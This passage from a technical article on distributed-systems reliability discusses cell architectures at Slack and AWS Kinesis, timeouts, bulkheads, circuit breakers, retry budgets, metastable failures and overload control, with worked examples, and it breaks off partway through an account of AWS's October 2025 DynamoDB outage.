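Shuffle sharding is harder to use for servers that store data, because each customer's data has to be on every server in that customer's combination. AWS's *FAQ* on cells recommends using it only inside a cell, since a customer spread over two cells would connect them again.

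### Slack's migration

Slack, a workplace messaging service, built its cells for a different purpose. It runs most of its servers in several zones of one AWS region. On 30 June 2021, a faulty network link disrupted connections between one zone and the others for 48 minutes. AWS's systems removed the link, tested it and put it back, and it failed again that afternoon. In *Slack's Migration to a Cellular Architecture*, Slack asks why customers noticed at all, since the service ran in several zones to survive the loss of one.

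This happened because servers in every zone depended on servers in the others. A single user request could lead to hundreds of calls inside Slack. If a request requires 100 calls and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, about 1% of requests fail. Automatic checks did not isolate the bad zone because its servers looked healthy from inside it and unreachable from outside. Engineers could see the faulty zone on their graphs but had no quick way to take it out of service.

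Tern Stories' *We Should Be Able to Drain an AZ* is an interview with Cooper Bethea, who led the migration. He recalls an error rate of around 1%, which was high enough to annoy users but too low to justify an untested manoeuvre that would remove a third of the site's capacity.

Slack decided to treat each zone as a cell. A program would call only programs in its own zone, an arrangement Slack calls siloing. Engineers could then empty a zone by changing where users' requests entered the system. Slack set four requirements for this:

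- most traffic should leave the zone within five minutes;
- the move should cause no errors for users;
- engineers should be able to return traffic in steps as small as 1%;
- the controls should not depend on the zone being emptied.

The five-minute target reflects Slack's promise to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year.

Moving the most critical services took a year and a half. Bethea's team began by diverting traffic from part of a zone roughly once a week and watching which programs still received it. At first they diverted traffic by making healthy servers fail their health checks. When too many servers appeared unhealthy, the load-balancing software treated the health reports as wrong and sent traffic to all the servers again. Slack later gave each zone an adjustable share of traffic, set separately from the health checks.

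Few of Slack's important services could simply be confined to one zone. Its main database, Vitess, keeps several copies of each portion of the data but accepts changes at only one, the primary. To empty a zone, Slack had to move the primary role elsewhere for thousands of portions, so the database team wrote software to do this quickly and safely. Slack's cache originally held each item on a single server, so Slack created copies in each zone and worked out where slightly outdated answers would be acceptable. Teams also had to start checking capacity in each zone instead of only the total.

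Slack's cells share data, so they can take over one another's traffic, whereas AWS's guide says cells are not primarily for failover. Slack can therefore move traffic out of a damaged zone before anyone understands the fault. However, customers are not assigned to a single cell, so a harmful request can still reach every zone. Slack's post does not compare outages before and after the migration, so it is better evidence of how much work such a change takes than of how much downtime it prevents.

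### Amazon Kinesis in 2020 and 2024

Amazon Kinesis, which carries continuous streams of data such as log entries, had major failures before and after AWS extended its use of cells. In 2020, cells already processed the streams, but a shared group of front-end servers checked every request and routed it to its cell. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains how those servers failed on 25 November.

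Each front-end server kept a thread for every other front-end server, so adding servers increased the number of threads on all of them. That morning, AWS added a fairly small number of servers, and every server in the group exceeded its operating system's thread limit. The servers could no longer complete their maps of which cell held which data, so they couldn't route requests to the cells. All these connections had made the router much more complicated than its job suggests. In a group of 5,000 servers, each would keep 4,999 of these threads. Dividing the servers into ten equal groups would reduce that to 499.

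The first alarms went off at 5:15 a.m., and engineers confirmed the cause at 9:39. They then had to restart many thousands of servers, but could restart only a few hundred an hour because building the maps used the same resources as handling requests. Kinesis returned to normal at 10:23 p.m., about 17 hours after the first alarm. Bloomberg News' *Amazon Web Services outage hits cloud customers* (2020) reported trouble with about two dozen AWS services and named Roku and Adobe among the affected customers.

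Some of those services had safeguards against such a failure. The login service Cognito stored data locally when Kinesis was unavailable, but a hidden bug made its servers stop and wait when that storage filled up, so people could not log in. AWS had begun dividing the Kinesis front end into cells and promised to speed up the work. Cells would keep each group of servers within a size that engineers had already tested, which would protect against other limits they didn't know about.

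On 30 July 2024, Kinesis had another major failure, but this time it stayed within one cell. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024) traces it to a new cell manager, a program that monitors the servers in a cell and distributes work among them. The affected cell, which only AWS's own services used, had unusually many shards (portions of data streams) with very little traffic.

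A routine deployment began at 9:09 a.m. and took servers out of service a few at a time. The cell manager distributed work mainly by traffic, so it gave a few servers a huge number of these quiet shards. Each server regularly sent a status message that listed all its shards. The longest messages took too long to send and process, and also delayed messages from other servers. When messages did not arrive in time, the manager marked healthy servers as failed and moved their shards elsewhere. The surge of moves overloaded the component that set up secure connections, and by 2:45 p.m. requests to the cell were slow or failing.

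Engineers reduced the less urgent traffic, then added capacity for secure connections. The cell was handling nearly all requests normally by 7:21 p.m. The other Kinesis cells worked throughout, including those that served customers directly. The gradual rollout of the new manager had not revealed the fault, because the other cells where the manager had run for months did not have this pattern of work.

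The cells limited the failure of Kinesis, but many customers were affected anyway. CloudWatch Logs, which collects log entries for AWS customers, depended on the failed cell, and other services depended on CloudWatch Logs. Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, lost log entries. S3 delivered notifications late, and AWS did not clear the backlog until the early hours of 1 August. As with Datadog's machines, the percentage of cells that fail can greatly understate the effect on customers, here because one cell supported important services. AWS could spread each internal service over several cells so that part of it keeps working when one fails, but the service would then be exposed to failures in more cells.

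As of July 2026, AWS's list of major outages included no later Kinesis failure. Still, two failures with different causes are too few to show how much the cells improved reliability.

Customers' settings also affected the outcome in 2024. Some programs on ECS, AWS's service for running containers, used the default log setting, which makes a program wait until it can deliver its log entries. These programs stopped answering health checks when CloudWatch Logs failed. Programs set to continue without waiting ran normally, at the risk of losing some log entries.

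## Setting timeouts, bulkheads and circuit breakers

Dividing customers among cells limits how many of them a failure can affect, but one slow dependency can still tie up every thread or connection in a cell. Engineers prevent this with timeouts, bulkheads and circuit breakers. A timeout is the longest a program will wait for a reply. A bulkhead is a fixed limit on the threads, connections or memory that one dependency or customer may occupy. A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing dependency for a while, then tests it with a few calls.

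### Why a slow dependency is often worse than a dead one

If a program has crashed but its computer is still running, the computer usually refuses new connections within about a millisecond. The caller can then show an error or carry on without the answer. If the program is slow instead, callers get no such signal, and each one holds a slot while it waits. Dice's *Netflix Gives Data Center Tools to Fail* (2012) describes the same problem at the streaming company Netflix, where slow responses backed up queues and threads. In one Netflix incident, a backend's median response time rose from under 100 milliseconds to over a second, and the servers ended up rejecting more than 80% of requests.

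One of the booking company's cells receives 1,000 requests a second and has 130 slots, of which 100 are busy on average. Suppose 200 of those requests each second call a program that recommends similar concerts and normally answers in 50 milliseconds. By Little's law, requests waiting for recommendations occupy 200 × 0.05 = 10 slots on average. Other work occupies 90, and 30 are free.

If the recommendation program slows to two seconds, its callers need 200 × 2 = 400 slots. The 30 free slots fill in about 0.15 seconds. The average request now takes 0.49 seconds instead of 0.1, so 130 slots can serve only about 265 requests a second. Nearly three-quarters of all requests wait or fail, including purchases, even though buying a ticket doesn't require recommendations.

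| Recommendation program | Slots its callers need or hold | Free slots in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (50 milliseconds) | 10 | 30 |
| Crashed, refuses calls in 1 millisecond | 0.2 | about 40 |
| Slow (2 seconds), no limits | 400 | none (360 too few) |
| Slow, 200-millisecond timeout | 40 | 0 |
| Slow, same timeout and a bulkhead of 20 | 20 | 20 |

The timeout alone leaves the cell exactly full on average, so it would be overloaded about half the time. Once 20 recommendation calls are in progress, the bulkhead makes any more fail immediately. Customers still get no recommendations, but they can buy tickets. The bulkhead needs the timeout too. Without it, 20 calls that never got a reply could hold their slots indefinitely, and recommendations would stay off even after the recommendation program recovered.

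### Choosing a timeout

Many programs run with their framework's default timeout. According to AWS's *REL05-BP05 Set client timeouts* (2022), many frameworks set that default to infinity or too high a value. Writing to a log can also be a remote call, as some ECS customers found when their containers hung in July 2024.

Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how the company picks a timeout. Engineers decide what share of healthy calls they are willing to cut off, such as 0.1%, and look up how long the dependency takes to answer the other 99.9%. If 99.9% of recommendation calls finish within 180 milliseconds, 200 milliseconds is a reasonable timeout. Netflix aimed for the 99.5th percentile of latency. It typically released a new call with a generous one-second timeout, measured it under real traffic for 24 hours, and then tightened the setting.

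Small error rates add up over many calls, as they did at Slack. If loading a page takes 100 calls and each has a 0.1% chance of a false timeout, 9.5% of page loads will have at least one.

Amazon's method needs adjusting in some cases. Clients on the internet may be on the other side of the world, so engineers have to allow for the slowest reasonable network. They also need to add some margin when a service answers nearly every call in about the same time. If the median is 48 milliseconds and the 99.9th percentile is 50, a timeout of 50 would turn a slowdown of a few milliseconds into a near-total failure, especially if clients retry.

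Engineers also have to know what the timer covers. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds, which worked well except just after deployments. The timer included the time to set up a secure connection, which new servers had to do on their first call. The team first raised the timeout, then made servers open their connections before they received traffic. Other timers leave out the connection set-up or the DNS lookup, so a call can last much longer than the timeout.

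The library *adaptive timeout* adjusts timeouts automatically based on recent response times, within a minimum and maximum that programmers can set. Without the maximum, the timeout would lengthen as the dependency slowed, and each call would hold its slot for longer.

A timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. If a call to the payment company times out, the customer's card may or may not have been charged. When the booking program retries, it should send the same order number so that the payment company can recognize the repeat and charge the card only once.

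### Passing deadlines down a chain of calls

A timeout frees the caller's slot, but AWS points out that it does not always free resources on the server. Unless the server detects that the caller has stopped waiting, it will keep working on the response. To prevent this, programs can pass on a deadline with each call, which is the time by which the whole request must finish.

Suppose a customer's request must finish within one second. The booking program takes 300 milliseconds to check the login, then calls the reservation program and includes the remaining time, 700 milliseconds, in the call. The call waits 600 milliseconds for a free thread. The next step is a database query that normally takes 250 milliseconds, but only 100 remain, so the reservation program returns an error without starting the query. If the query had a separate one-second timeout instead, the database could still be working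 on it 0.9 seconds after the customer saw an error.

Programs usually send the time remaining instead of a time of day, because two computers' clocks may differ. gRPC, a widely used framework for calls between programs, works this way. Some work should finish even after the deadline, such as recording a payment that has already gone through. The booking company can put that work in a queue with its own time limit.

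### Sizing bulkheads

The bulkhead is set to 20 because the square-root rule gives 10 + 3√10, or about 19.5. If calls arrive at random, the bulkhead rejects about one in 535 during normal operation.

That figure assumes a single limit for the whole cell, but each server usually enforces its own. Suppose the cell has ten servers with 13 slots each. Dividing the bulkhead equally gives each server two slots for an average of one call in progress, so random variation makes it reject 20% of calls on an ordinary day. Five slots per server would cut this to 0.3%. But in a slowdown, even with the 200-millisecond timeout, recommendation calls would then hold about 32 slots across the cell and leave only 8 free. A good limit is easier to find with a few large servers than with many small ones.

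One way to build the limit is with a thread pool, which gives each dependency its own small set of threads. The thread handling the customer's request passes the call to the pool and waits, and it can move on when the timeout expires even if the call itself is stuck. Thread pools use extra memory, and switching between threads adds work. *Integrating Hystrix Circuit Breakers For Reliability and Performance*, from the outdoor retailer REI, shows how to calculate a pool's worst-case capacity. If no call lasts longer than 200 milliseconds, each thread can handle at least five calls a second, so REI's 50 threads can handle at least 250 calls a second.

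A semaphore counts calls in progress, and the program rejects new calls when the count reaches its limit. The call runs on the request's own thread, which adds almost no overhead. However, the semaphore cannot enforce a timeout (InfoQ, 2012), so it suits only calls that have a reliable timeout of their own. In 2012, Netflix was making more than 200 billion calls a day behind semaphores and more than 10 billion through thread pools. FullContact's *Dealing with Failure in a Distributed System* describes an in-house tool, essentially a semaphore, that the company built partly to have fewer settings to get wrong.

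A per-customer bulkhead protects customers from one another. The booking company cannot reserve a slot for each of 10,000 customers in a cell with 130 slots, but it can limit each customer to four at once. A ticket reseller's runaway program then takes up only four slots, although eight such programs would use up all the free ones.

Separate bulkheads also give less protection if their dependencies fail together. If six dependencies with 20 slots each all relied on the same slow database, calls to them could hold 120 of the 130 slots. The map of shared items shows which dependencies should have a joint limit.

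Netflix advises against enlarging a bulkhead that is rejecting calls during an incident. In its example, 100 servers can each open 10 connections to a dependency, and together they normally use 200 to 300 of the 1,000 possible connections. When the dependency slows down, they use all 1,000. Doubling the limit would probably just leave 2,000 connections open to a dependency that is already slow.

### How a circuit breaker works

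With a timeout of 200 milliseconds and a bulkhead of 20, the cell still sends the slow recommendation program up to 100 calls a second, and each one delays a customer without any benefit. A circuit breaker stops most of these calls. *Five principles of circuit breakers* (Brodie, 2020) explains that timeouts exist mainly to protect the caller, and circuit breakers mainly to protect the service it calls.

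*Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes three circuit breaker states. Their names come from electrical circuits, so calls flow when the breaker is closed.

| State | What happens to calls | When the state changes | Example setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go through, and the breaker counts failures | It opens after too many failures | More than 50% of at least 20 calls in 10 seconds |
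| Open | They fail immediately | It becomes half-open after a wait | 5 seconds |
| Half-open | A few go through as tests | It closes if they succeed and reopens if one fails | One test a second |

The closed-state settings are the defaults for Hystrix, Netflix's circuit-breaker software, as given in LogicBig's *Spring Cloud*. The test rate comes from TChannel's *Circuit Breaking*, which also requires every test to succeed over five time windows before calls resume.

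With these settings, a breaker is too slow to replace a bulkhead. If the recommendation program suddenly starts failing every call, the last ten seconds still include mostly successful calls at first, so the failure rate takes about five seconds to pass 50%. Without a bulkhead, the cell's free slots would run out in 0.15 seconds. A shorter window would open the breaker sooner, but also more often during harmless blips.

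The breaker also has to count the right errors. Fowler, in *Circuit Breaker*, advises that some errors are normal and should not trip the breaker. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe two cases at the food-delivery company DoorDash where breakers counted the wrong errors. In one, a bot sent badly formed requests to the site. A program deep in the system correctly rejected them, but another program turned the rejections into general server errors. A breaker counted these and opened, which caused an outage for other users.

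In the second case, a program called four others at the same time. When one returned an error, the software cancelled the remaining calls. A circuit breaker counted the cancellations as failures and cut off a program that had never received a request.

If work can wait, an open breaker can postpone it instead of rejecting it. Slack does this in the system that tests and deploys its code, deferring some jobs when the services they depend on are overloaded.

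### From *Release It!* to adaptive limits

Engineers commonly credit the circuit breaker to Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007). Netflix popularized the idea when it published Hystrix as free software in 2012. Netflix's servers depended on dozens of other programs, and Hystrix wrapped each call to them in a timeout, a bulkhead and a breaker, and showed their state on a live dashboard.

Each wrapper had its own settings, and Netflix had more than 100 types of call. Settings also go out of date when systems add and remove servers automatically, because a fixed limit on requests soon stops matching the real capacity. Netflix created a later library, *concurrency-limits*, partly to address this problem. Netflix explains in its notes to *Hystrix* that it has stopped active development and shifted its focus to limits that react to a program's current performance. It still planned to keep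 Hystrix in existing programs and use a similar library, resilience4j, in new ones where it made sense.

Adaptive limits borrow from the way computers avoid congestion on the internet. One method, called Vegas, compares the current response time *W* with the lowest one recently seen, *W*ₘᵢₙ, which approximates the time a request takes when nothing is queueing. If the current limit is *L*, the estimated number of requests in the queue is:

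*Q = L × (1 − W*ₘᵢₙ*/W)*

If the limit is 20 concurrent requests and the minimum response time is 50 milliseconds, the program estimates that 10 requests are queueing when the response time is 100 milliseconds, and 19.5 when it is two seconds. The program lowers the limit when the queue is too long and raises it when the queue is short, so nobody has to work out the right limit in advance.

Uber's *Cinnamon Auto-Tuner* (2023) describes how the company adapted Vegas for its own services. One practical reason to use response times, according to an engineer writing on DZone, is that they rose before processor use or error rates did in every traffic surge the team examined. But they can also rise for other reasons. According to the notes to the library *congestion limiter*, a brief pause while a program clears its memory can cut the limit too far, and the capacity of a newly started program is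 not yet known. GitLab's *Gitaly Adaptive Concurrency Limit* proposes a compromise in which software adjusts the company's existing limits instead of replacing them.

### When a breaker makes a partial failure total

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, objects that circuit breakers "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures", which works against services that engineers have deliberately divided. His example in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) is a database that stores names from A to H, I to R and S to Z on separate servers. Suppose a surge of requests for names starting with A overloads the first server. If a breaker treats the whole database as down, it also blocks requests to the other two servers, which were still working. If the breaker stays closed, it does nothing to help.

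Sharing one circuit breaker across cells causes the same problem. If a partner website calls the booking company through one breaker and one of the ten cells fails, about 10% of the partner's calls fail. A breaker that opens at a 50% failure rate stays closed and keeps sending calls to the failed cell, while one that opens at 5% cuts off customers in all ten cells.

DoorDash had a failure of this kind when a bug in one type of order stopped customers from cancelling any order. Meiklejohn and colleagues use a simplified version to show how ordinary programming habits contribute. Programmers often write one shared function for all calls to another program. If they put the circuit breaker on that function, errors in cancelling payments also block new payments. Giving each operation its own function and breaker fixes this, though it repeats some code. Separate functions do not help if takeaway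 and delivery orders use the same operation and differ only in the data they send. For those cases, the researchers propose breakers that consider the path a request has followed or the data it contains. They have not measured how well these designs work.

Finer breakers are the most direct answer to Brooker's objection, but he doubts that callers should know so much about how another service works inside. A program in Twitter's advertising system, for example, kept 24 separate connections in its code, one for each shard of another program. Dividing the calls also leaves each breaker with less data. If a server makes 20 calls a second to a dependency with 24 shards, each breaker handles about eight calls in ten seconds, which is below Hystrix's minimum of 20, so it would never open. The overloaded service could instead report which of its parts is in trouble, but then both the service and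 its callers have to support the same kind of report.

Alternatively, the breaker can block only retries and always send the first attempt. Brooker simulated this with 100 clients in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022). It avoided extra load at high failure rates, but the breakers began to trip at about half the intended failure rate because each client estimated the rate from its own small sample. With more clients, each sending fewer requests, they tripped at even lower rates. The simulation did not model overload, so it gives little evidence of how the method would affect a service's recovery. First attempts still take up slots, so the caller also needs a bulkhead.

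Brooker's objection is strongest where a mistaken breaker would do the most damage. If the booking company's breaker wrongly cuts off recommendations, customers miss a few suggestions, but if it wrongly cuts off payments because one bank is having trouble, nobody can buy a ticket. The company could use a simple breaker for recommendations and rely on a timeout and bulkhead for payments. Its router already identifies the cell for each request, so it can have a separate breaker for each cell without needing extra information.

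### Why fallbacks fail when needed

When a circuit breaker opens, the program has to manage without the dependency. Hystrix let programmers supply a fallback, and Netflix reported an incident in which one gave users a reduced but working service. Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result and uses an outage from around 2001 to illustrate the danger of fallbacks.

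Amazon's website began showing shipping speeds for every product. The data came from a supply-chain database that could not handle all the website's requests, so each web server kept a cache. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up, and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. If the servers had not fallen back to the database, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

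A test with one failed cache would not have found the problem, because a single server's extra queries were harmless. Fallbacks often contain faults like this because they rarely run. They may go unused for years while traffic grows and the engineers who wrote them forget how they work. They also tend to start during an outage, when spare capacity is already short.

The amount of work a fallback does helps reconcile Netflix's experience with Amazon's. Leaving recommendations off the page requires no other program and reduces the load, but calculating them from the seat database would add 200 queries a second to a system that ticket sales depend on.

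Amazon prefers static stability, which here means sending data to servers before they need it. For example, AWS sends new security credentials to its rented servers many hours before the old ones expire. The booking company could send each cell a list of popular concerts every hour. If an alternative is essential, Gabrielson recommends running it all the time alongside the main method, for the same reason that Atlassian prefers recovery systems that are used daily. The booking company could show the popular list to 1% of customers every day.

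## Controlling overload and retries

When a call times out, retrying it often works because the cause was brief, such as a lost message or a restarting server. But if the call failed because the service was overloaded, retries make the problem worse by adding to the load.

Retries also multiply along a chain of calls. Suppose a customer's phone app tries to reach the booking program up to three times. For each attempt, the booking program calls the reservation program up to three times, and for each of those calls, the reservation program queries the database up to three times. If the database is failing, one tap on "buy" can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database queries. The simplest remedy is to let one layer retry and have the others pass the error back.

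### How an overload outlasts its cause

The booking company's ten cells have 1,300 slots in total, and each request occupies one for 0.1 seconds, so the cells can handle 13,000 requests a second. Normal demand is 10,000. Suppose tickets for a popular band go on sale, and a short surge leaves 26,000 requests waiting, which is two seconds' work. Callers give up on each attempt after one second, so if the servers ignore deadlines and process requests in order of arrival, every answer comes too late to use. Each caller makes three attempts, so normal demand becomes 30,000 requests a second, and the backlog keeps growing by 17,000 a second long after the surge has ended.

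This is a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. In this example, the overload depends on both retries and wasted work. If every finished request were still useful to a customer, the servers would be serving 13,000 customers a second, more than the number arriving, and the backlog would shrink.

A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of first attempts. With a 10% budget, demand cannot exceed 11,000 requests a second, so the backlog shrinks by 2,000 a second. After 6.5 seconds, the wait falls below one second. Callers then get answers in time and stop retrying, and the remaining backlog clears in about four more seconds.

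Retry budgets also multiply along a chain. If three layers each have a 10% budget, 10,000 customer requests can become 13,310 database queries (10,000 × 1.1³), which would still slightly overload a database that can handle 13,000.

### What past outages show

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure". It gives simplified examples from Facebook but no data on how common such failures are. Brooker (2021) thought the paper important but said it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

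In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They looked for a temporary trigger, a feedback loop that kept the system overloaded afterwards, and typical repairs such as heavy load shedding (rejecting some requests so that the rest can be served). They found 21 cases and studied another from inside Twitter, making 22 failures at 11 organizations. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable.

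Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of incidents involved a surge in load. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by reducing the load directly. Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, and the researchers had to use their judgement where reports lacked detail. The counts therefore show that metastable failures recur in severe outages, but not how often an ordinary overload becomes metastable.

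Huang and colleagues also derived a condition under which a service cannot get stuck. If its normal capacity is *C* and retries can multiply its load by at most *w*, it will always recover once the trigger has gone, provided that its normal load is below:

*C / w*

This version assumes that overload does not reduce capacity. With three attempts per request, the booking company's limit is 13,000 ÷ 3, or about 4,300 requests a second, far below its normal 10,000. With a 10% retry budget, the limit is about 11,800, so normal demand is safe.

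Above the limit, recovery depends on the details of the trigger. The researchers ran MongoDB, a widely used database, on three servers and temporarily reduced the main server's processing power. Clients waited three seconds for each reply and retried up to four times.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load (requests a second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
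| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stuck |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that got stuck, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600. The database had not recovered when the experiment ended at 500 seconds. A difference of one second or two percentage points of processing power determined whether a run got stuck, so a service that survived one surge may not survive a slightly larger one.

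Feedback loops can also form without retries. At Twitter, a load test lengthened a service's queue, and the waiting requests filled its memory. The software then spent more time clearing memory and less time serving requests, which lengthened the queue further. Engineers cut the load to more than 20% below a level the service had handled earlier, but the queue was still over 50% longer than it had been at that level. The service recovered only after they restarted it. Limiting the queue might have broken this loop, but a retry budget would not have.

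### Predicting which services can get stuck

Testing every combination of timeout, queue length and retry policy under load would take too long, since a single test can last a day or more. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) describes tools, developed partly at AWS, that narrow the search. A mathematical model that runs in seconds identifies risky settings, a simulation checks them in minutes, and engineers then test the worst ones on real servers.

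In one example, a server can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In a simulation, demand rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to five. The server stayed overloaded with a queue limit of 150 requests but recovered with a limit of 35. The longer queue rejects fewer requests, but when full it takes 15 seconds to process, so the server processes requests that clients have already abandoned. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so clients still get answers in time.

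*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses a related model that also predicts how far engineers must reduce the load to recover. In its example, a server with the same capacity normally receives 9.5 requests a second, and clients retry three times. The server was still stuck ten minutes after a surge, but cutting arrivals to eight a second let it recover quickly. The condition from Huang and colleagues guarantees recovery only below 2.5 a second (10 ÷ 4). Because that is a worst-case limit, engineers who relied on it alone during an outage might turn away far more customers than necessary.

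Other researchers look for the feedback loops themselves. In *Modeling Metastability* (2025), Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues prove that a system in their simplified model can be metastable only if it contains a loop. A loop alone is not enough, since an ordinary queue contains one but always drains. *CSnake* (2025) is a tool that injects faults in separate test runs and combines the results to find chains of failures that lead back to the first failure. It found a previously unknown chain of this kind in HBase, an open-source database.

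Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is only a symptom, though most earlier work treats it as the underlying problem. In their account, each part of the system takes sensible steps to recover, but those steps disturb another part, and poor scheduling keeps the cycle going. In their model of a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, serving original requests before retries could prevent a retry storm without making callers wait longer between attempts. In practice, this requires callers to label their retries. They also report a metastable failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Looking only for overload could miss such a failure.

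These methods are new. The AWS researchers report that their models helped them reproduce failures within hours instead of weeks, but none of this work yet shows that services using such tools have fewer outages.

### What callers can do

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends allowing at most three attempts per request and giving each client a retry budget, which limits its retries to 10% of its requests. A client can enforce the budget by adding a tenth of a token to a counter for each new request and removing a whole token for each retry. The client can still retry after an isolated failure, but it soon runs out of tokens when every request is failing.

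With exponential backoff, a caller doubles its wait before retrying after each failure, for example from one second to two and then four. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait. If 1,000 calls fail together and every caller waits exactly one second, all 1,000 retries arrive together. If each caller instead picks a random delay between zero and two seconds, about 500 arrive each second. Jitter also helps when many servers restart together. In June 2025, a surge of restarting servers slowed Google's recovery from an outage.

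Callers that use backoff still need a retry budget. Backoff ended the retry storm in the 2026 model, but callers in that model never stopped retrying, so their increasingly long waits kept reducing the rate of retries. The booking company's callers stop after three attempts, and if the overload lasts longer than their delays, backoff only postpones the extra 20,000 requests a second.

Callers can also hold back first attempts. Google's client-side throttling, described in the same book, has each client count the requests its program tried to make over the last two minutes and how many the service accepted. The client then rejects new requests itself, without sending them, with probability:

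*max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))*

If the program made 1,000 requests, the service accepted 300 and *K* is 2, the probability is (1,000 − 600) / 1,001, or about 40%. The client therefore sends about 600 of every 1,000 requests, twice as many as the service accepts. The extra requests let the client detect when the service has recovered. With a lower *K*, the service would have fewer requests to reject, but clients would take longer to detect that it can accept more.

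Unlike a circuit breaker, this method reduces traffic gradually. It also avoids the problem Brooker described, in which a breaker blocks a whole database because one of its three parts has failed. If the service still accepts two-thirds of requests, the formula gives zero when *K* is 2, and the client sends everything. However, the method works only if the service rejects excess requests promptly. If the service accepts them all and answers too late, the client has to count the timeouts as rejections.

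### What the service can do

A service cannot rely on its callers to limit their requests, so it needs limits of its own. Rate limiting caps how many requests each caller may send in a period. A common method is the token bucket, which gains tokens at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each request uses one token. If the booking company gives a ticket reseller five tokens a second and a bucket that holds 20, the reseller can send 20 requests at once when the bucket is full and then five a second. In any minute it can send at most 320 (20 + 5 × 60). The router is a good place for this limit because it can reject excess requests before they reach a cell.

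Rate limits protect customers from one another but don't prevent a general surge. If each of a cell's 10,000 customers used its full five requests a second, the cell would receive 50,000 requests a second but could handle only 1,300. The cell therefore also needs load shedding based on its total load.

Suppose a cell that can serve 1,300 requests a second receives 2,000. It can reject about 700 of them immediately and serve the rest on time, instead of serving everyone late. But rejections also use capacity. If each takes a tenth as much work as serving a request, the cell can serve only about 1,220 a second, and if 13,000 arrived each second, it would have no capacity left for anything except rejections. Engineers therefore also want callers and routers to stop excess requests before they reach the cell.

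The cell should keep its queue short. At 1,300 requests a second, a queue of 260 adds at most 0.2 seconds, which leaves most of a one-second deadline for the work. The servers should also check each request's deadline as the request leaves the queue.

Choosing which requests to reject is partly a business decision. The booking company might first drop recommendations, then searches, then attempts to reserve new seats, and keep accepting payments for seats that customers already hold. Google marks each request with one of four levels of importance and passes the mark to every program that helps answer it. Without a shared mark, a program deep in the chain of calls cannot distinguish a query for a payment from one for a recommendation.

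Backpressure is a signal from an overloaded component that makes its callers slow down. It works best between programs that can wait. For example, the program that sends confirmation emails can pause when the email service reports a full queue, and customers will get them a little later. Backpressure works poorly on people, who may reload a slow page, so the company has to turn some of them away at the edge of the service, perhaps by giving them a place in a virtual waiting room.

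### WeChat's controller and a successor

Load shedding is harder when one task needs several calls. If buying a ticket takes four calls and each overloaded program rejects half its requests at random, only one purchase in 16 succeeds (½⁴). The other purchases use capacity before they fail.

WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, handled overload with a controller called DAGOR, which Zhou and colleagues describe in *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (2018). DAGOR ranks requests first by type of business, such as payments or messages, and then by a number calculated from the user's identity. Every program uses the same ranking, so if one program accepts a user's request, the others will probably accept that user's later requests too. The user numbers change every hour so that DAGOR does not always reject the same people's requests.

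Each program counts as overloaded when requests wait in its queue for more than 20 milliseconds on average, and it then raises the minimum rank it accepts. DAGOR uses waiting time instead of total response time because another program can also cause a slow response. As a form of backpressure, each reply includes the program's current minimum rank, so callers can drop requests that it would reject anyway.

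WeChat had used DAGOR for five years by 2018. In experiments, tasks that called an overloaded service several times succeeded more often with DAGOR than with older methods that ignored the connection between calls. A later system, TopFull (Park and colleagues, 2024), uses machine learning to adjust the rate at which each type of request enters the service. In its inventors' tests on open-source test applications, TopFull completed 1.82 times as many requests on time as DAGOR, but DAGOR has a long record in a very large service.

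### AWS, October 2025

The outage that began in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 October 2025 lasted about 14 and a half hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in less than three. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes a DNS error followed by an overload that continued after the repair.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. A program called the Planner regularly lists the load balancers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate zones and write these plans into DNS. Each Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it starts. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, two of them interfered with each other:

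1. One Enactor had started to apply a plan but was unusually slow, and the Planner had produced many newer plans in the meantime.
2. A second Enactor applied the newest plan everywhere and began deleting very old ones.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote DynamoDB's main regional address with its old plan, because its earlier check was out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

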